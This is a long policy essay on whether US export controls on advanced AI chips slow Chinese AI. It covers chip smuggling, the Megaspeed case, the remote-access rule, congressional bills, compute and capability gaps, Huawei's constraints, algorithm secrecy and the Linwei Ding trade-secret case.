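Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China, because the trade is secret. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range is more informative than the median, because smuggling at the low end would be a minor problem, while at the high end it would supply several of the largest data centres that China could build.

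Court cases establish much smaller quantities, but with much more certainty. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be a little over 5,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of the median estimate for one year. The cases don't show whether prosecutors are catching a small fraction of the trade or the estimate is too high.

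The 880,000 chips that the government licensed for sale to China come to about six times the median estimate for a year's smuggling. If the sales had gone ahead, far more computing power would have reached China legally than illegally.

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. The US government suspects it of helping China obtain restricted chips. According to a *New York Times* account summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

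An Entity List entry reflects an official judgement of risk, a much lower standard than a conviction. In this case the government cited a significant risk that Megaspeed was involved in diversion, according to Business Standard's *Five takeaways from Jensen Huang's 11-hour questioning in Washington*. The article also mentions a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. No court has ruled on either claim, but if the Bloomberg report is right, some of the chips that Washington has never agreed to sell to China are already there.

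The case became a political crisis because of Huang's personal relationship with that executive, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies it. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. On 1 December, members of two House committees questioned him behind closed doors for almost twelve hours.

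It is uncertain what Huang conceded there. The Tech Portal's *Jensen Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips were diverted* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who took part, said Huang had accepted under oath that some of Nvidia's chips went to China despite the controls, which would reverse years of denials. But it notes that, by some accounts of Meeks's remarks, the chips weren't necessarily Nvidia's. Business Standard reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Huang didn't know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped. The committees haven't released a transcript.

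On Tuesday, Huang wrote that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my ...". For a public Senate hearing two days later, he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the second statement could still be true even if investigators found that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Huang maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

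What Huang believed, and not only what happened, matters legally because export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge. The Republican Brian Mast, one of the questioners, accused him of "willful blindness". In judging whether chips can be kept from China, though, Huang's beliefs matter less than whether the chips arrived there. Even a seller acting in good faith may not know where its chips are a year after delivery.

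### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to use one abroad. Until November 2026, for example, it could rent restricted Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them over the internet. The law didn't cover this. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

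Renting gives Washington a way to cut off Chinese users that smuggling doesn't, because the operator can end the contract. Chinese AI companies seem to have understood this. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes them looking for more rented capacity abroad in early November because they expected tighter rules.

Days later, in the middle of the month, BIS (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, to restrict remote access. It took effect on 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

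Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, a figure from TechCrunch that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. If those chips ran for three months at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the amount at which the Diffusion Rule would have started controlling a model's weights. So the threshold allows much ordinary business and research but not training a frontier model at one site.

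Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out several provisions against workarounds:

- The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among connected sites.
- It covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and other customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf.
- If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

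The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

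The rule's legal basis is less solid than that of the chip controls. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate this kind of service. The rule avoids this problem by controlling what happens to the hardware, but a data centre company could still challenge it in court. Enforcing it will also take more work than checking a customs declaration, because officials have to find out who is behind a cloud account in another country and keep checking for as long as the chips are in use.

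### The bills in Congress

The executive branch has made almost all the decisions so far, and it can reverse them as quickly as it reversed itself on the H20. Congress is now trying to make such reversals harder. A Reuters explainer in The Standard describes four bills.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in exports of advanced chips and block exports of the most advanced. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools for China. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing power.

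Congressional leaders have agreed to put most of this into the annual defence authorization bill, which has passed every year for decades. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had given it. The package includes the first three bills, and the remote access provisions are now part of the AI Overwatch Act.

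The final text wasn't public by then, and neither chamber had voted on it. Reports also differ on how long the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, called it permanent. If Chinese companies could buy the same chips after 18 months, the ban would delay them by less than one chip generation, though Nvidia would have moved on to better chips by then. Chip provisions have also been removed late in the process before. In 2025 the same annual package included a bill that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed.

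Toolmakers have already won concessions in the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one lets them apply for permission. It also starts with a period of negotiation with allies, after which the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign firms whether or not their governments agree. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, so the cost to the Netherlands would be considerable. Restricting servicing is still promising, because a lithography machine, unlike a finished chip, needs its manufacturer's engineers and spare parts for years, and the supplier can withhold them after the sale.

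Location tracking would address Huang's claim of ignorance. Nvidia and other companies had argued that it was untested and perhaps technically infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where their chips are. This would help most with chips that are moved out of a known data centre. It would do little to help investigators detect a Chinese company training a model on chips that are where they should be, so the rental rules are also necessary.

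The laws would also need an agency that can enforce them. According to The Business Times, both parties say the agency responsible for export controls is short of experts.

### China's own controls

China can restrict exports too. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and many other products. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Car factories in several countries soon ran short of magnets.

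In October 2025 China announced far broader export rules that closely resembled the American ones. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products, even those made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. China would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. Three weeks later Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept its April rules, and the United States suspended a recent rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it.

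Other countries have rare-earth ore and know broadly how to refine it, so they could replace Chinese supplies within several years if they were willing to pay for it and accept the pollution. China would probably take longer to replace TSMC's chips and ASML's chipmaking machines. But a car factory cut off from rare-earth magnets stops within a month, and a threat that works quickly can be the stronger one in a negotiation even if it doesn't last.

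It may already have weakened the American controls. In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department had held off adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The report doesn't establish that rare earths were the reason. Meeks complained the following month that the department hadn't listed any Chinese companies since October, the month of the truce, and that this was the longest such gap in more than a decade.

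## Have the chip controls held back Chinese AI?

China clearly has much less compute than the United States, and its best models are roughly half a year behind. Whether the chip controls caused either gap is still in dispute. Arguments about the controls tend to treat the compute gap, the model gap and the effect of the controls as one question.

### The compute gap

According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more. This ratio doesn't apply to the two countries as a whole, because Chinese giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance have large stocks of chips.

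Estimates of national AI compute depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. Measured by chip ownership, Epoch AI puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, a share that had been falling. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode, puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1, while the IAPS figures in the previous section imply 5 to 1.

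China got a good part of its compute despite the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the processing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes only a fifth to smuggling and nearly a quarter to renting chips remotely, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Part of the difference is probably that Epoch AI left chips rented abroad out of its smuggling estimate. Excluding rented chips from the think tank's total raises smuggling's share to slightly more than a quarter.

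Chinese factories can't yet replace the chips that the controls keep out. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured by computing power, Huawei's expected output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei would therefore make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch's range.

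### The capability gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 150. Epoch measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal.

Epoch AI found that, by this measure, Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and has been as short as four months. Every model at the frontier during those years was American.

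In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3, which came third on one widely used index of model quality. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. But a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

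These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Between releases, a country falls another month behind each month, provided its rival keeps improving. If China had only one developer, and it released a model every six months that was four months behind at launch, China's lag would grow from four months to ten before the next release and average seven. Lambert wrote within days of K3's release, when the gap was at its smallest, while Epoch's average covers every day for three years.

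The estimated gap also depends on which tasks are tested. Before K3, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten a year earlier. This estimate covers only one skill and uses narrow tasks, which suit open-weight models relatively well. AISI's longer tasks gave different results. Moonshot also ran K3's published tests at the model's maximum effort setting, which may overstate how well it performs in everyday use. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, found that K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 in long coding sessions, which would put it about four to six months behind. Ball works for a competitor, but his estimate is close to the others.

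A gap in time can also look quite different from a gap in capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take nearly seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. If an American company released a much better model two months ago, a Chinese model that matches the previous best is only two months behind, however large the jump was.

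A test that has become too easy can understate the gap between models. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed (Caixin Global, 2026). But when both sides' models get nearly everything right, another six months of progress may add only a point or two to a model's score.

The gap may now be growing again. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Half a year, give or take a few months, is still a reasonable summary of the evidence.

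### Why isn't China further behind?

The history of the lag can't show what the controls did, because the ECI data starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls. The lag shrank while the controls were in force, which critics take as a sign of failure. Given how little compute Chinese developers have, it is surprising that they aren't much further behind.

Suppose capability depends only on the compute used in training, and the leader multiplies its compute by g every year. A rival that grows equally fast but has only 1/k as much compute will trail by

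lag in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

If the leader triples its compute every year (g = 3) and has ten times as much as its rival (k = 10), the lag is about 25 months. The growth rate is only illustrative, but the observed lag of about seven months is much shorter, so something else must be helping Chinese developers.

One possible explanation for the short lag is that Chinese labs had more chips than the controls were meant to allow. Besides the A800s and H800s that the first rules permitted, they have smuggled or rented many better chips. If the Institute for Progress is right, more than two-fifths of China's compute comes from smuggling and renting. After K3's release, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also pointed to rented chips, although he credited Moonshot's small team with making up for much of its chip shortage. To the extent that these extra chips explain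 the short lag, the controls were too easy to get around, and tighter ones would hold Chinese AI back more.

Another is efficiency. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). OpenAI had fully released o1 a month earlier, and Epoch's estimate for that model, which it calls speculative, is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on an earlier model, GPT-4o, and needed relatively little compute for the later stages of training. If both figures are right, DeepSeek used a tenth as much compute as OpenAI. R1 was slightly less capable, with an ECI score about 3 points below o1's.

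More efficient training methods help a country catch up only if it gains more from them than the leader does. If both sides learn to train a model with half the compute, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Epoch doubts that Chinese developers invent such methods faster. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

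Copying a known result is cheaper than achieving it first. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Lambert also thinks catching up costs less than making the breakthroughs. But American companies can copy Chinese methods too, especially published ones. Moonshot says changes in design and training made its K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, and competitors can study many of those changes.

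Chinese companies can also train on the answers of American models, and American federal agencies have accused six of them of doing so. Analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought this was not the only explanation. Epoch considers training on these answers the most useful of the shortcuts, but doubts that all the shortcuts together can fully make up for a tenfold shortage.

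The controls may have caused some of the efficiency. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, says Moonshot developed its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips. Such improvements make the controls less effective, since a company that loses half its chips but learns to use the rest better has lost less than half its capability. It has gained overall only if the improvement is worth more than the missing chips and the company would never have made it without the controls.

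Chinese developers may also spend a smaller share of their compute on serving users. Suppose an American company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to answer customers, while a Chinese company has 10 and uses 2. The American company has 40 left for research and training and the Chinese company has 8, so the gap there is fivefold rather than tenfold. Lambert thinks something like this has happened, because AI became popular later in China, but he admits there is very little data. The advantage disappears when a model becomes popular. So many people wanted to use K3 that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers.

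The remaining explanation is that chip controls take years to have an effect. Chinese companies still have the chips they bought under the looser early rules, and manufacturers stocked up before each new restriction. This argument is hard to disprove, since a supporter of the controls can always say that the effects are about to arrive. But Epoch does give a date for one of them. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026.

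### What a counterfactual would need

Measuring the effect of the controls would take estimates of several things that didn't happen:

- *How many chips would Chinese companies have bought?* China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have had fewer chips in any case. Beijing might also have discouraged purchases, as it did with the H20 and H200.
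- *How much better would those chips have made their models?* This depends on how quickly capability rises with compute.
- *What would they have done differently?* With plenty of chips, they would have had less reason to smuggle, to rent abroad or to save compute.
- *What would American companies have lost?* Foundries can make only so many advanced chips, so some of China's might have come out of American orders.

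Small changes in these assumptions make a large difference. Suppose that without the controls China's shortage would have been threefold instead of tenfold. The formula then gives a lag of 12 months instead of 25. If efficiency and the other advantages cut any lag to the same fraction, 7/25, China would be a little over three months behind today without the controls, so the controls account for nearly four of its seven months. If those advantages are instead worth a fixed 18 months, China would be six months ahead. The second result is hard to believe, but the available data doesn't show what the right rule is.

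It would help to know which Chinese capabilities depend on the United States. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate "homegrown" capabilities, built with China's own compute, talent and data, from "US-derived" ones, which come from sources such as smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. They want to know what would happen to the gap between Chinese and American models if American companies slowed down. The same breakdown would show how much more the controls could achieve, since tighter rules can take away smuggled and rented chips but not Chinese engineers.

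November's rule on rented compute may be the best test so far of the chip controls. Moonshot rents much of its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay that model until 2027 as well. Z.ai has meanwhile released an improved version of a smaller model.

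These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and the rule isn't the only thing that changed. One source blamed part of Z.ai's delay on American companies' better defences against others training on their models' answers. Comparing Chinese companies could help separate the two causes. Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and Alibaba of such training, so both presumably face the same defences. But Alibaba has a stockpile of Nvidia chips and designs its own. If Moonshot falls behind schedule in 2027 and Alibaba doesn't, the shortage of chips is the more likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect, since Alibaba is also far richer and has said that its own compute shortage may get worse.

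### Do the controls help Huawei?

The strongest argument against the controls is that they help China build the industry they are meant to hold back. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, which are faster and have better software. When Washington blocks the sale of those chips, Huawei gets customers it could not have won from Nvidia, and the revenue pays for better chips and more factories.

Customers also help improve a chipmaker's software. Nvidia's CUDA became so good partly because leading AI companies used it intensively and found its weaknesses. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind, but Chinese developers who are short of chips have a strong incentive to help fix it. Epoch thinks this could become self-reinforcing, as better software attracts more users, who find more problems to fix. If it does, the controls will have deprived American companies of a huge market and created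 a competitor that can sell to the rest of the world.

There are already signs that China is developing its own alternatives to American chips. Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and is set to nearly double its output this year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to be used in training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. As early as August 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions.

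Huawei's production problems make that last claim hard to accept. Its chips come mainly from SMIC, China's leading foundry, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch expects TSMC to keep about that lead until 2030, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

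Huawei could compensate by making larger chips, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, Epoch calculates that only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density. This is probably why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, while its previous chip used two of about 665.

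Memory is currently an even tighter constraint. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the memory it makes of this kind is usable. Epoch expects half of this year's Ascend chips to use slower memory instead. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much as Chinese factories could supply that year, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

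Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei already has enough customers. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and that Beijing would create a market for Huawei whatever Washington did. The second argument looks stronger now that Beijing has turned away the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could provide until at least 2028 or 2029. On this view, allowing the sales would help Chinese AI developers immediately and do little to slow Huawei.

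This reply depends on the controls on chipmaking equipment. The ban on finished chips increases demand for Huawei's, but the ban on lithography machines limits how many Huawei can supply. With both in force, Huawei cannot meet demand. If the equipment controls failed while the chip ban continued, Huawei would have a protected market and could supply it, and the critics would be right.

The reply also gets weaker with time. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide for Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By 2030 Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips, which would let it fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Export controls don't cover most of the tools that join the layers.

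Software can improve before the factories do, although progress so far has been uneven. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Each such attempt teaches Huawei something it would have learned more slowly if DeepSeek had been free to buy any chips it wanted.

Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be less than a fifth of Nvidia's in 2028. A government that thinks the next few years will decide the competition in AI can therefore accept the risk of strengthening Huawei. If the competition lasts for decades, that risk may be the controls' most serious drawback, because a China that makes its own chips will no longer need American ones.

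## Can algorithms and know-how be kept secret?

Even if China had plenty of chips, it would need to know how to use them. American companies spend heavily to develop this knowledge, and how long they can keep it secret depends on the form it takes.

A published idea, such as a new design for a model's memory, is open to anyone who can read the paper. A recipe is the set of choices behind a model, including the mix of data, the order of training stages and hundreds of settings. Companies often keep recipes secret, and a secret recipe stays exclusive until somebody leaks or rediscovers it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully write down, like an engineer's sense that a training run is about to fail. A rival can acquire it only by hiring people who have it or by developing it through practice.

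### From a paper to a frontier model

Most language models are transformers, which compare each word with all the earlier words in a text, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. To avoid this, some researchers give the model a fixed-size memory, a grid of numbers S. For each word, the model computes a value v to store and a key k for finding v again.

Such a memory soon fills up. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), a paper from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, combined two earlier ways of clearing it:

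S_new = α · S_old · (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

The number α, between 0 and 1, makes the whole memory fade, as in an earlier design, Mamba2. If α stays at 0.9, an entry that nothing overwrites shrinks to about a third of its strength after ten words. The part in brackets, from another earlier design, DeltaNet, erases whatever was stored under the same key (I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself). The last term writes the new value. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. In the paper's tests, the combination did better than either earlier design.

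That was in December 2024. In October 2025, Moonshot described a closely related method, Kimi Delta Attention, which lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, and by July 2026 it was in Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Interconnects, Olmo Hybrid, from the American institute Ai2, and recent versions of Alibaba's Qwen use the same family of ideas, while Nvidia's Nemotron models use something closer to Mamba.

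The idea therefore took about 19 months to get from an American paper into a Chinese frontier model. The paper was public, so the delay came from adapting and testing the idea. American companies could read the paper on the same day as Moonshot. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses anything similar, because neither publishes its designs.

Moonshot also credited K3's efficiency to "refined training and data recipes". A competitor can't do much with that phrase.

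### How long a secret recipe lasts

The academic near-copy of AlphaFold 2, mentioned earlier, is a good test because its makers had only an outline of DeepMind's method. DeepMind showed in November 2020 that its system predicted protein shapes far better than any other. A University of Washington team described its own, somewhat less accurate system, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021, a month before DeepMind published its full method and code. The work took seven months for a leading group with more than two decades of experience in protein structure, and newcomers might have needed years.

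OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was also the only one of its kind for just a short time. The company released a preview in September 2024 but hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, before many American companies had released one. Epoch AI notes that several other developers followed within months. DeepSeek also published its method, so others didn't have to rediscover it. When several companies can work out a method independently, any one of them can end its secrecy by publishing it.

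Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy did it less than seven weeks later. Landy had been close for some time, so Bannister's example may not have helped him much. In research, however, the effect is easy to explain, because the pioneer has to pay for the projects that fail.

Suppose a company can think of eight ways to make a model reason better. Each takes a month to test, and there is a one in five chance that one of the eight works. Four times out of five, the company spends eight months and finds nothing. Otherwise it finds the answer after four and a half months on average. Over many such projects, it spends

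(0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4.5) / 0.2 = 36.5 months

of testing for each success. Once a competitor has shown that one of the eight works, the expected cost falls to 4.5 months. If the competitor's product also gives enough away to rule out six of them, it falls to 1.5 months.

Real imitators are rarely sure that the answer is on their list, so they save less. A company that sells its product can still hide the details, and the leading companies hide many more than they used to. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the makeup of the training data and the training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A six-month embargo makes sense if DeepMind expects others to find the same results within a year or so.

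### What export law leaves alone

The US government could in principle forbid companies to send their methods abroad, but its export rules contain a large exemption. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology and software stop being subject to the rules once they count as published. According to BIS, the exemption also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers send to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers with the intention of making them public. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it.

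So the law can help a company protect a method it wants to keep secret, but it can't stop the company or a university researcher from publishing. The exemption has exceptions, such as some encryption software and files for producing firearms. Officials could try to add one for AI, but they would face an argument that began over encryption almost fifty years ago.

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed RSA, a method that lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The recipient multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anybody can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it, and nobody has found a practical way for ordinary computers to work them out from a large enough product. After *Scientific American* described the method that summer, about 4,000 people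 wrote in for the paper. *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023) says the number later rose to 7,000. They had to wait until December for their copies.

Part of the reason was a letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. In the letter, Joseph Meyer warned of prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications.

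Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who was due to present papers there, asked the university's lawyer for advice. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls the lawyer saying that applying arms-export rules to cryptography research would violate the constitutional right to free speech, but that only a court could settle the question. The lawyer told him Stanford would defend him and pay for appeals, but he could still go to jail if he lost them all.

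According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), the NSA disavowed the letter, and the RSA team presented its paper as planned. Schneier adds that the work arguably did more for foreign cryptography than anything released since, so Meyer's worry wasn't foolish. But the episode is a weaker legal precedent than its fame suggests. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes Meyer's warning as unofficial, and no court ruled on whether the government could have stopped the papers.

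RSA also shows how little secrecy can achieve when other people are able to find the idea themselves. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept it from the public until 1997, but the MIT team found it independently only four years after Cocks did.

### People who change jobs or countries

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, makes it easy for engineers to take what they know to a competitor, because its courts almost never enforce contracts that bar employees from joining one. Trade-secret law still forbids engineers to take files or reveal specific secrets, but it lets them use their general skills and experience in a new job.

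The movement of AI researchers between China and the United States has mostly helped the United States. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which supports Jeffrey Ding's argument against shutting out Chinese students. Higher American salaries are one likely reason they stay.

Beijing has begun to restrict foreign travel by its AI experts. In 2025 officials reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*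 reported that the spouses and children of certain executives also needed permission. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and it isn't clear how many people the restrictions affect.

China has also published some of its travel rules. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes regulations, in force since 15 September, that let the government stop citizens from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security". People who break the law abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

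One cause of official alarm was Manus, an AI company that started in China, moved to Singapore and then agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal, and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country while it investigated.

Travel limits can keep experts in China, but they may also push out talented students, because someone who expects to lose the right to travel at 30 has a good reason to emigrate at 22. The limits also make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit from abroad. Still, the Chinese government evidently believes its companies now have knowledge worth protecting from Americans.

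### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI know-how concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models in its data centres. While still at Google, he took part in investor meetings for one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his identification card to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China.

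A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Those counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to about a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

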